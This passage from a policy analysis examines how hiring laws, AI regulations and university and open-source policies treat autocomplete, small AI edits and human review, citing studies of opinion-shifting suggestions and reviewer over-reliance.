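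The last two rows describe the same software and differ only in the recruiter's habits. Nobody opens the files of the 180 people, so no one has reviewed the output for them with other relevant information, and the ranking has probably replaced a human decision. Whether California's rules cover the company could therefore change from day to day, depending on how rushed the recruiter is. Colorado's test is steadier here because it depends more on what the software produces.

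California's employment rules would normally cover the ranking because it facilitates a hiring decision. But the company could argue that it is using exempt "spreadsheet software", at least while the recruiter still makes the decision. It couldn't argue this if the same model produced the same ranking in a recruitment platform. The company's discrimination liability shouldn't depend on which program displays the list, so a court might treat the model as a tool separate from the spreadsheet software.

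### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to automated hiring and promotion tools only if they "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making." Employers that use such tools must have them audited each year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

The city's rules define this influence narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies solely on its score, ranking or other simplified output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Groves and colleagues showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition.

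In the hiring spreadsheet example, an employer can easily avoid New York City's law by changing the weights. If the ranking counts for 40% of the decision, and experience and a test count for 30% each, the law applies because the ranking has the most weight. If the ranking counts for 30% and the other two count for 35% each, the law doesn't apply. The ranking still affects who gets an interview, and Colorado would probably still treat its influence as material. California's threshold is higher than New York City's, because even a ranking with the most weight falls outside California's privacy rules if a person is properly involved.

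In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Of the 267 employers that were then advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and another said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city. One employer in the study had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was outside the law's definition.

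The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have given one too little weight for the law to cover it. The students also couldn't see notices that employers sent only after someone applied, and the sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates. Because employers decide whether the law covers them, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required, a situation the researchers call "null compliance." Two employers could use the same model, and only one might need an audit.

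Employers may also have used this freedom to keep bad results private. An audit compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally suspect discrimination when the ratio is lower than that. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer risks at most about $547,500 a year in fines for one continuing violation, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

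Gerchick and colleagues later found more audits, but still not many. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 116 by early November 2024, spread over 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Such software often, but not always, includes automated screening, so the gap between the two figures overstates how many companies should have published an audit.

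In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Enforcement depended on complaints, but when the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

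Part of the law's failure comes from weak enforcement, and a better-worded threshold wouldn't have fixed the hotline. But the threshold also makes enforcement harder. The department and the Comptroller's staff both checked audits that employers had chosen to publish, so they couldn't identify employers that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply. The department has since agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It will need them because an employer's website doesn't show how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

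## How do universities, publishers and software projects exempt small AI help?

New York City leaves employers to judge whether its hiring law covers their software. Universities and open-source software projects depend on self-assessment even more, because students and programmers mostly work alone, and a finished essay or patch (a proposed change to a program's code) rarely shows which tools produced it. Their policies mainly cover whether someone may use AI for a piece of work and whether they must disclose it. A student who breaks the rules might lose a grade, and a programmer might have a patch rejected.

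### Exempting Grammarly by name

Grammarly is a writing assistant best known for checking grammar, and many universities mention it by name. Georgetown University's undated guide *AI Tool Usage Permission & Disclosure* lists it with Microsoft Editor and Google Suggestions among the spelling and grammar tools that "likely do not require disclosure until otherwise stated". By contrast, a sample syllabus in the University of Rochester's *Developing Clear Course GenAI Policies* bans all generative AI, including "editing software such as Grammarly".

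The University of Notre Dame took the stricter view in August 2024. An instructor's ban on generative AI there now also covers AI-powered editing tools unless the instructor says otherwise, according to *University classifies Grammarly as generative AI* (2024) in The Observer, the student newspaper. The university had handled ten cases involving Grammarly that May, all of which ended without disciplinary action. Professors had noticed essays that didn't match students' earlier writing. The students would deny using AI, then mention that they had run the paper through Grammarly or something similar.

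Notre Dame's professors disagreed about the change. Damian Zurro, who teaches writing, told The Observer that Grammarly lets inexperienced writers discuss ideas with their professors instead of losing marks for grammar. He feared the policy put the whole product on the wrong side of a "bright line". Patrick Griffin, a historian, thought even the older features let students "go on autopilot". Their underlying disagreement was about what students should learn to do unaided, which classifying the product can't settle.

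The product has also changed. Grammarly (2025) launched AI agents for students and professionals in August 2025, and by March 2026 Chapman University in California was offering them to all its students and staff (*Grammarly AI Agents Now Available to the Chapman Community*, 2026). These agents can help with a document's structure as well as its grammar. Read literally, "Grammarly is exempt" would now cover them too. Georgetown's wording partly avoids this because it exempts the *use* of Grammarly for spelling and grammar.

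Texas State University's *Course AI Usage Statements* distinguishes Grammarly's core tools from its generative ones. The core tools suggest improvements to the spelling, clarity, fluency and tone of the student's existing text. The generative tools write or rephrase text in response to a prompt, and students must switch them off if the professor has banned AI. This rule is easy to follow as long as Grammarly lets students turn off the generative tools and keeps them separate from the core ones. But a tone suggestion and a prompted rewrite could produce the same sentence, and only the prompted rewrite would break the rule.

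### Exempting a kind of change

The University of Birmingham forbids the tone suggestion as well. Its *Using Grammarly responsibly within your academic work*, also undated, allows students to accept corrections to spelling, punctuation and basic grammar from software or another person. It forbids changes to structure, argument or tone, even when the student chooses which suggestions to accept.

Birmingham's rule works well for new products. It would in principle allow an agent that fixes only commas, but not a friend who rewrites a paragraph. The rule is stricter than the EU's exemption for standard editing, which allows some stylistic polishing.

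The rule is harder to apply to individual edits. Birmingham allows a tool to shorten "At the present time" to "Currently", but not to shorten an essay specifically to meet a word count. The same deletion could therefore be allowed or forbidden depending on why the student makes it. A student who accepts forty suggestions in a row also has to work out which kind each one is, and the software may not label them in the university's terms.

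Publishers have made a similar distinction. In September 2023, Amazon began requiring authors who self-publish through its Kindle service to tell the company about AI-generated text, images and translations. They didn't have to report AI-assisted work, in which the author creates the content and uses AI to edit or refine it. Text first written by AI counted as AI-generated no matter how heavily the author edited it. The academic publisher Springer Nature has likewise exempted AI copy-editing of human-written text, but not the generation of new content.

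These exemptions assume a finished draft, so they fit autocomplete poorly. The AI Act's condition on improving completed human work has the same problem. When the author and the software both write parts of a sentence, it's hard to say whether the person or the software wrote it first.

### Exempting a few words or lines

At Yeshiva University in New York, the *Undergraduate Artificial Intelligence in Teaching and Learning Policy* (2026), dated August but with its effective date left blank, "deliberately does not distinguish between assistive and generative AI tools". The stated reason is that assistive tools increasingly run on generative engines. Professors instead choose one of five levels for each assignment, from no AI at all (the default) to work designed around AI.

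Even at the no-AI level, students may use spellcheck, grammar underlining and "autocomplete of a few words". These features must be built into or integrated with the word processor, so the source of the help matters as well as its size. If a student's essay needs one comma, she can accept the word processor's correction, but pasting the paragraph into a chatbot to get the same comma would be misconduct. The distinction presumably exists because the chatbot could easily do much more, and the professor wouldn't see it.

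As with the email that autocomplete mostly wrote, a student could accept a hundred short suggestions without exceeding the limit.

Programmers have tried more exact limits. Linebender, a group of open-source projects, allows contributors to complete single lines and small blocks of routine code without disclosure. As a rule of thumb, it suggests disclosing any completion that contains several semicolons, which usually end statements in the Rust programming language. It also warns that writing a comment to describe some code and then pressing Tab a few times "is almost identical to using an agent". Linebender's guidance handles small suggestions that add up better than Yeshiva's limit does.

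Counting semicolons is easy, but it's a crude measure of how much the software decided. One Rust statement can chain together a dozen operations over many lines, while three short statements might only set three numbers to zero.

The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, which covers the Rust language's main repository, uses a better measure. It treats a change as trivial if there is no other way to write it or the alternatives are nearly identical. Examples include fixing a typo and copying out a type signature that other code already determines. The policy links this idea to copyright law's threshold of originality. Length is therefore a poor guide, since a long completion can be trivial if the programmer's earlier choices determine it, and even a few lines can be substantial if they contain a clever algorithm.

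Renaming a field in ten places would probably count as trivial on this test, even if an agent did all of it, because once someone has chosen the new name, each edit can be written only one way. The Rust Project explicitly treats editor auto-completion like chatbot output, so the test doesn't depend on autonomy.

Contributors must disclose even trivial AI changes. In the discussion thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a programmer with repetitive strain injury in both wrists said that completion saves keystrokes and worried about accessibility. Someone replied that the disclosure requirement was "probably overboard". Another participant pointed out that Copilot's completions range from typo fixes to edits across several functions, and thought they therefore couldn't always be called insignificant.

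All these limits concern text that ends up in the finished work. An idea from AI may matter more, and institutions' rules on such ideas vary widely. At Yeshiva University, asking AI for an outline counts as using AI on the assignment, even if the student writes every word. Linebender wants contributors to disclose code that follows a plan proposed by a language model. The Rust Project lets contributors generate possible solutions in private, learn from them and write something from scratch without disclosing that they used AI.

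Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, has no exemption for small help. In April 2024, its council banned any contribution created "with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools", as Górny (2024) announced in *AI policy approved*. Read literally, the ban could cover a grammar checker that corrects one word in the documentation. The council cited concerns about copyright, ethics and quality, and said it could revisit the ban for a tool that raised none of them. On Gentoo's mailing list, Jérôme suggested refining the wording to accept automatically generated content if, among other conditions, a person had reviewed it, taken responsibility for it and flagged the tool.

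### How Ghostty changed its rule

In 2025, Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, began requiring its contributors to disclose AI help. The code editor Zed then adopted a similar rule, which Bulatov's *Add a "mandatory PR contents" section in the contribution docs* describes as paraphrased from Ghostty's notice. Zed's version exempts "trivial tab-completion" limited to single keywords or short phrases.

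In January 2026, Hashimoto tightened Ghostty's rule so that outsiders could submit AI-generated work only for issues the project had already accepted. Writing as mitchellh in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (2026), he explained that agentic programming had removed the effort that used to limit poor contributions, and said these had increased tenfold or more. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* requires disclosure of AI use "in any form", with no exception for completing a keyword. Maintainers, who review and merge contributions, are exempt because they have shown good judgement.

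By May, Ghostty also required newcomers to have a maintainer vouch for them before opening any pull request. They have to describe their proposed change in their own words, without AI. People who repeatedly submit poor work go on a public list, which other projects can use to block them too.

Within about a year, Ghostty went from asking how a contribution was made to asking who was making it. Hashimoto and many of the maintainers use AI daily, and he is emphatic that he isn't against it. But he could no longer tell from a plausible patch that anyone had worked on it, and a disclosure didn't show that either. The new system also burdens careful newcomers who use no AI, since they too have to ask before they can contribute.

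### Making a person answer for the result

LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any AI tool. They must read everything the tool generates before asking others to review it, be able to answer questions about it, and accept full responsibility as its author. They should also label contributions that contain "substantial amounts of tool-generated content", but the policy gives no number to define "substantial".

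LLVM's AI policy mainly aims to protect reviewers' time. A contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it, and a bad patch can fail that test whether or not AI wrote it. A 2025 draft, *LLVM AI tool policy*, added a guideline that newcomers should keep their patches small. The final version keeps this as advice but requires a human to take responsibility for every contribution. According to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the project had managed without a formal policy until AI increased the number of nuisance contributions during 2025.

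LLVM keeps one rule based on autonomy, a ban on agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. A programmer may have an agent write a patch, but a person must approve it before the agent submits it.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also puts responsibility on a person. Under its *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. Only a human can legally certify this. A separate "Assisted-by" line records the AI's help.

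This line used to name the agent and the exact model. In July 2026, Corbet circulated Christian Brauner's proposal to replace both with "LLM" because the names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information (Corbet, 2026, *coding-assistants*). By September, one developer's copy of the Linux kernel documentation had the shorter wording.

The proposal kept an older exemption under which contributors shouldn't list basic development tools, such as git, gcc, make and "editors". This was uncontroversial when editors were only used for typing, but Cursor, which can run AI agents, is also an editor. A sensible contributor would still report using an agent inside an editor, but it is less obvious whether they should report a variable name that the editor completed.

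In *docs* (Rostedt, 2025), an earlier exchange on the kernel developers' mailing list, Sasha Levin asked where to draw the line between completing variable names and writing a whole function from a comment. Steven Rostedt compared the question to copyright, where nobody can say exactly how much code a person may copy. He said he would document any algorithm he wouldn't have thought of himself, as he already does with algorithms he finds in books. He would also disclose trivial work if the tool had done most of it.

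UIS DevOps, a software team at the University of Cambridge, has almost reversed the usual treatment of autonomy. Its *Generative AI Usage Policy*, last reviewed in October 2026, approves two coding tools for project work, Claude Code and GitLab Duo, and directs staff to use their official agents. It forbids AI tools and extensions that the university hasn't licensed. The policy therefore allows an agent that rewrites a file and tests it but bans a free autocomplete extension that finishes one line.

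This makes sense for an employer worried about where its code and passwords go. The university's contracts stop the AI companies from training models on its code, and a free account has no such contract. The team requires disclosure of all AI help, however small. The team says its disclosure format partly follows the Linux kernel's, but the format still records the model's name because the team wants to know which tools its staff use. When an agent opens a request to merge code, whoever ran the agent counts as the submitter and must review the changes first.

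### The same patch under three policies

Suppose a programmer needs a function of twelve 40-character lines that converts text such as "10 MB" into a number of bytes. She first writes it with tab completion, typing about eight characters per line and accepting the rest, which is what she would have typed anyway. The software supplies 384 of the 480 characters, or 80%.

She then deletes the function and asks an inline agent to write it. The agent produces the same twelve lines. She reads and understands them.

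The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, an open-source graphics project, exempts "tab-completion of single lines of code you would have otherwise written yourself" but forbids agent-written pull requests.

| Project | Tab completion, line by line | Inline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | Allowed without disclosure | Forbidden, and may lead to a ban |
| Rust Project | Must disclose, and may have to meet the conditions for the agent | Must disclose, add tests and find a willing reviewer first, among other conditions |
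| LLVM | Allowed if she has reviewed it, with a label if the generated part is substantial | The same |

Graphite accepts a function written one line at a time with autocomplete but rejects the identical function when an agent writes it. Its maintainers could reasonably answer that someone who writes one line at a time has probably thought about every line, while many people who submit an agent's work haven't. But Graphite also lets contributors paste in fewer than 40 lines from a chatbot if they check each line and disclose it, so it would have accepted the same function copied by hand from a chatbot under those conditions.

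Rust's policy doesn't specify whether a reviewer should assess tab completion line by line or across the whole function, and the result depends on which she does. Once a programmer has typed the start of a line, there may be only one sensible way to finish it, so each completion looks trivial. But there are many ways to write the whole function, and the software may have selected among them.

LLVM's rule gives the most consistent result, because 80% is substantial by any ordinary standard. She may still not think to label the first version, because writing it felt like typing.

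### Who discloses, and who can tell?

About half of Ghostty's pull requests carried an AI disclosure within weeks of the 2025 rule, according to *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, an interview published by SpecStory, which is developing software to record AI coding sessions. This shows that many people will disclose AI help when asked, but not what share of AI users did. If 60% of the pull requests involved AI, about five in six of those were disclosed, compared with about five in nine if 90% did.

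The figure is far above Amplifying's 21% for public pull requests on GitHub. But Ghostty asked about all AI help, not just agents, and its contributors may use more AI than most programmers do.

Corbet mentions that at least one kernel maintainer removes the "Assisted-by" lines before accepting patches, so the kernel's history would understate AI use even if every contributor were honest about it.

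UIS DevOps has the AI tool add the disclosure when it writes the commit (the saved record of a change), so programmers have less to remember. This suits agents, which often write commits themselves. Autocomplete only fills in text, so the programmer has to remember when committing that some of the lines were suggested. Use of the least autonomous tools may therefore be the hardest to disclose reliably.

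Reviewers often try to identify AI from style. Notre Dame's professors grew suspicious of writing that seemed "bland" or "robotic", and in at least some cases a tool had changed it. The students apparently didn't regard this software as AI. The ten cases don't show how many AI-edited essays went unnoticed, or how many students wrote bland essays on their own.

Detection software has the same difficulty with small help. TXST's *AI Use in Academic Work*, an older page for its teaching staff, warns that legitimate help from Grammarly might set off a detector. At Yeshiva University, a detector's result can prompt a conversation but can't by itself support a finding of misconduct. The university relies more on drafts, version histories and asking students about their work. These can show whether a student developed an argument, but probably not whether software finished a particular sentence.

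The Rust Project tells reviewers that "style is not evidence" and that they needn't investigate whether a contributor used an LLM. It says that people writing in a second language, neurodivergent people and those who over-explain are the most likely to be falsely accused. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, adds that a polished patch is no longer a sign of effort and understanding. Reviewers had relied on that sign to decide whom to help, and Rust's main repository had 1,281 open pull requests at the time.

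### Can a vague rule guide honest people?

Nelson, who wrote the original version of Rust's policy, concedes that parts of it are unenforceable and says that this "is not a bug". The policy is meant to remove plausible deniability. Someone who has read a clear rule must either follow it or knowingly break it, and moderators can then respond to the dishonesty without proving much about the code. The Rust Project compares this to rules against money laundering, under which a false statement can be easier to prove than the crime it hides. The project's set penalty for lying is a warning, and repeated lies may lead to a ban.

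Imprecise limits are defensible in a software project. Linebender doesn't need to specify exactly when two semicolons become several, because a contributor who is unsure can add a sentence of disclosure, and little is lost if the reviewer thinks it unnecessary. Contributors and reviewers also tend to deal with each other repeatedly, so they benefit from a reputation for honesty.

The defence is weaker where disclosure brings extra requirements. Contributors who tell the Rust Project that they used an agent have to find a willing reviewer in advance and write tests, no matter how hard that is. In the thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a contributor with more than 100 accepted or submitted pull requests complained that the policy would send high-quality work to the "slop" queue. Rust has reasons for the extra conditions, but people can avoid them by passing an agent's work off as ordinary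 typing, so they have a motive to describe it as autocomplete.

The Rust Project also uses disclosures to apply a limit on AI-written code. If more than half of the pull requests merged in six weeks are LLM-created, the project stops merging new ones for at least ten days and until the share falls below half. With 300 merged pull requests, the 151st LLM-created one would trigger the pause. The classification of a few doubtful cases could then determine whether other people's work has to wait.

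At a university, an honest mistake can have much more serious consequences. Notre Dame's students may have sincerely believed that Grammarly wasn't AI, and so not known that the rule applied to them. When The Observer reported on Grammarly's new classification as AI in November 2024, the university had not yet sent students a general message about it.

Yeshiva University protects students who ask whether a use of AI is allowed, without defining small help exactly. If a student follows the professor's written answer, nobody can later treat the permitted use as misconduct. If the professor doesn't answer before the deadline, the student must follow the strictest reasonable reading of the rules and note the unanswered question in the submission. However, someone who has used autocomplete for years might never think to ask.

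## Does human approval keep a capable tool within the exemption?

Software projects such as LLVM let contributors use almost any AI tool, provided a person reads the result and takes responsibility for it. Several laws also give weight to human approval, but its effect varies. In California, having a human reviewer can exempt a hiring tool from the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. In Colorado and under the EU's high-risk rules, adding a reviewer doesn't exempt the tool.

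### What a reviewer has to do

Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes California's test of human involvement, which requires a reviewer to understand the software's output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads every file but has to follow the software's ranking fails this test, as does a director who could overrule the ranking but never opens a file.

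The test sets no minimum review time. Some commenters asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to require "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency refused because, in its view, analysing an output already includes taking the necessary time. Others wanted a looser test, under which a reviewer would analyse outputs "when appropriate" and wouldn't have to check each one. The agency refused that too, though it said reviewers don't have to go through "all" the information.

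A recruiter with 200 ranked applications must therefore spend as long as the analysis requires, and the employer makes the first estimate of that time. Reviewing all 200 takes nearly 17 hours at five minutes each, or 100 minutes at 30 seconds each.

Employers have a strong incentive to meet the test at least nominally. Littler, an employment law firm, points out that employers can remove even sophisticated AI from the rules "entirely" through meaningful human involvement. The National Law Review expects relatively "high-up" people to do the reviewing, presumably because they have the authority to change decisions, though they may also have the least time for it.

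There is a reasonable case for California's approach. In a letter published by the California Privacy Protection Agency, one commenter described a business that consults a review website before choosing a plumber. A person makes the final decision, and nobody would naturally call the choice automated. But this example assumes the person is still choosing, which is less obvious when a recruiter works down a ranked list of 200 strangers.

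A law can recognize degrees of human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the Colorado Privacy Act, which is separate from the state's 2026 AI law, covers "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing as well as solely automated processing.

Colorado's 2026 law uses review as a remedy. After a tool has influenced a decision against someone, that person can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider any available, relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output".

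It is hard to prove that a reviewer defaulted to the software's output, since an honest reviewer may often agree with it. A company could make the review more convincing by having the reviewer read the application before seeing the score, but the law doesn't prescribe any order. The company also only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". If nine of 180 rejected applicants ask for one, the company reviews at most nine files.

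In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission takes the position that human involvement can't change a system's intended purpose, and so can't change its classification under Annex III. Human oversight is a duty that comes with high-risk status, so it would be odd if performing it removed that status. The person's role can still serve as evidence under the Article 6(3) filter. For example, if officials always finish their assessment before the software is used on it, that helps the provider show that the software only improves completed work.

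Human approval matters much more under the EU's labelling rule for published text on matters of public interest, which requires no label if the text has been reviewed and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject, and the European Commission treats fact-checking as a minimum. An editorial policy alone doesn't count, and neither does automated review. An arrangement like Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks actions in place of the user, therefore wouldn't exempt a newspaper from labelling.

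A newspaper can also lose the exemption after the review. Suppose an editor checks and approves an AI-written article about contaminated tap water. An inline agent then shortens it to fit the page and removes the sentence limiting the warning to one district. The article now needs a label unless someone reviews it again, because substantive changes by AI after sign-off void the exemption. Correcting a comma presumably wouldn't void it. The editor's approval covers only the version she checked, which matters more when software can keep revising a page unattended.

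| Rule | What the person must do | What this changes |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy rules | Understand and analyse the output, with authority to change the decision | The tool falls outside the rules on automated decisions |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Consider the primary evidence without defaulting to the output | The rejected person gets a second look, but the tool stays covered |
| EU draft guidelines on high-risk systems | Oversee the system | Nothing, except as evidence under the Article 6(3) filter |
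| EU rule on public-interest text | Check the substance and take editorial responsibility | The text needs no visible label |
| EU rule on direct interaction | Properly review and send the reply | The recipient needs no AI notice |

### Is accepting a suggestion a decision?

California's test and the two EU transparency exemptions assume that a person can judge an output independently. The usual defence of autocomplete similarly assumes that the words belong to the writer because she could have ignored the suggestion. Researchers have tested this by giving people biased suggestions.

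In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw grey suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now very old. The researchers had given the model hidden instructions to argue for one side. Each press of Tab accepted one word, so accepting a whole sentence took many separate approvals.

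People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those with no assistant to argue in their writing that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect on attitudes was fairly small (0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one), but it came from a single short task.

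Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. Those who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the model's side, by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but those who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20. Few noticed the slant, and even among those whose opinion the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

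Jakesch and colleagues didn't measure opinions before the task, which is one weakness of the experiment. Instead, they asked people afterwards what they used to think, and the assistant had shifted those answers a little too.

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments from a later study of this problem by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests. The people who saw these suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, which shifted their opinions less than autocomplete did.

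About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This group selected itself, so the comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups. But if the result holds, a record of accepted suggestions would miss part of the assistant's influence.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the model's side, while the control group's didn't move. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

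This complicates the case for rules that rely on notices. According to the European Commission, the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI is partly meant to help them avoid over-relying on it. The EU exempts autocomplete from that duty, but the experiment suggests that a notice might not have helped much.

Suggestions can also change a text even when they contain no argument. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States each write four short pieces on topics such as a favourite food or festival. Some wrote alone, and others had suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers didn't tell the model to favour any culture, but its common suggestions for the food and festival topics included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

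A person can reject most of a tool's suggestions and still submit a text about half of which came from the tool. The 65 people with suggestions saw 12,015 and accepted 1,476, which is about one in eight and fewer than six per piece. Yet the software supplied on average 53% of the text in the Indian participants' pieces and 42% in the Americans'.

With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans and described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. This happened even though they changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of their pieces, slightly more often than the Americans did. Of the suggestions people rejected, 68.8% disappeared within half a second because the writer kept typing. Agarwal and colleagues think the writers may not have fully considered them.

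*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for such effects. People who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ideas on the screen. They still make decisions, but a writer who would have asked herself what she thinks about fracking now asks whether the suggested sentence is acceptable, and she will find many sentences acceptable that she would never have written.

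These experiments don't show that autocomplete deserves heavy regulation. In the two opinion studies, the researchers deliberately biased the models and measured only short-term effects. A routine completion, such as "arrive on Thursday" after "We expect it to", is unlikely to change anyone's political views. The length of a suggestion probably matters too. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, cites earlier research in which longer, paragraph-level suggestions had more influence on people's opinions. This supports exempting suggestions of a few words, but it also gives reason to doubt that accepting a whole paragraph with the same keypress shows as much human judgement.

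### Checking work that the tool has finished

Reviewing finished work is a different task, and better software can make people worse at it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs, and gave some of them AI recommendations of higher or lower quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. They spent less time on the CVs and were more likely to follow the AI's recommendations. It is rational to check a tool less when it is usually right, but its errors then get less scrutiny too.

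A reviewer's own standards may also shift with practice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which 50 people judged whether faces looked more sad or more happy, alongside a biased AI that they believed was another person. They gave the biased answer 50.5% of the time in the first round and about 55% in the last. Judging faces is very different from reviewing job applications, so this is only suggestive. But if something similar happens at work, a recruiter might come to agree with a ranking because using the software has shifted her standards toward its rankings.

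Programmers can be overconfident about AI-written code. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks for *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023). Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less, and put more work into their prompts, produced fewer vulnerabilities. The model was an early one and today's write much better code, so the error rates are out of date, but the overconfidence may persist because better code gives people more reason to trust it.

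With agents, the amount of work to check grows as well, and some simple arithmetic shows what a reviewer is up against.

Suppose an agent makes four errors in the 200 steps it takes to process a batch of customer refunds. A human reviewer checks every step and has a 90% chance of catching each error. If those chances are independent, the reviewer has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of catching all four. In roughly one such batch in three, the reviewer would approve at least one error.

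| Chance of catching each error | Chance of catching all four | Errors missed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.4 |
| 70% | 24% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 6% | 2 |

The last column is the better argument for review. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors reduces the average number from four to 0.4, which is far better than letting the agent run unchecked. But a rule goes wrong if it treats approval as proof that no errors remain. Over ten such batches, with 40 errors in all, the chance of catching every one is about 1.5%.

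The errors may not be independent. If all four come from one mistake, such as using the wrong exchange rate, a reviewer who spots the first will probably find the others, but one who doesn't know the right rate will miss all four.

Careful review also takes time. At 20 seconds a step, checking the batch takes 67 minutes. If the agent saved the company an hour of work, the review takes longer than that, and a manager will be tempted to ask for a quicker one. At five seconds a step, the review takes 17 minutes, but the reviewer is unlikely to catch 90% of the errors at that speed.

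### Can a reviewer make a bad tool look safe?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known case against relying on reviewers. It surveys 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the overseeing that the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm's problems. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's seller can more easily avoid responsibility.

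Green was writing about human review as a safeguard, but his argument is stronger against review as grounds for an exemption. When review is one safeguard among several, the other duties still apply if the reviewer is careless. Under California's privacy rules, review exempts the employer from duties that Manatt lists as notice before use, a right to opt out (with exceptions, including some for hiring) and a right to information about how the tool affected the decision. If the employer wrongly believes that its recruiters are reviewing the ranking properly, applicants lose all of these protections and will have trouble finding out.

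Some commenters likewise told the California Privacy Protection Agency that human oversight hadn't prevented patterns of bias in existing systems, and that people overseeing new kinds of tools may lack the expertise to question them. They recommended designing products to counter over-reliance and limiting how many cases each reviewer handles. The agency replied that discrimination law applies whether or not a person is involved, and that a reviewer who doesn't analyse the output fails the test. Both points are right, but the second helps applicants only if somebody investigates what the reviewer did.

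Green's objection applies less to Colorado's law and the EU's draft high-risk guidelines, because a poor review doesn't exempt a tool from them. But they also regulate some tools whose users check everything conscientiously. An employer that spends 17 hours reviewing 200 files may reasonably ask why it has the same duties as one that spends 100 minutes.

Green's argument also has good replies. Even imperfect review catches many errors, as the refund example shows, and removing the reviewer would usually make things worse. Review also gives other people someone to question. The EU's rule on published text applies this idea by requiring a person or company to be legally responsible for the publication, and the European Commission wants their contact details to be easy to find. Green doesn't propose to abolish human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence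 that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the tool.

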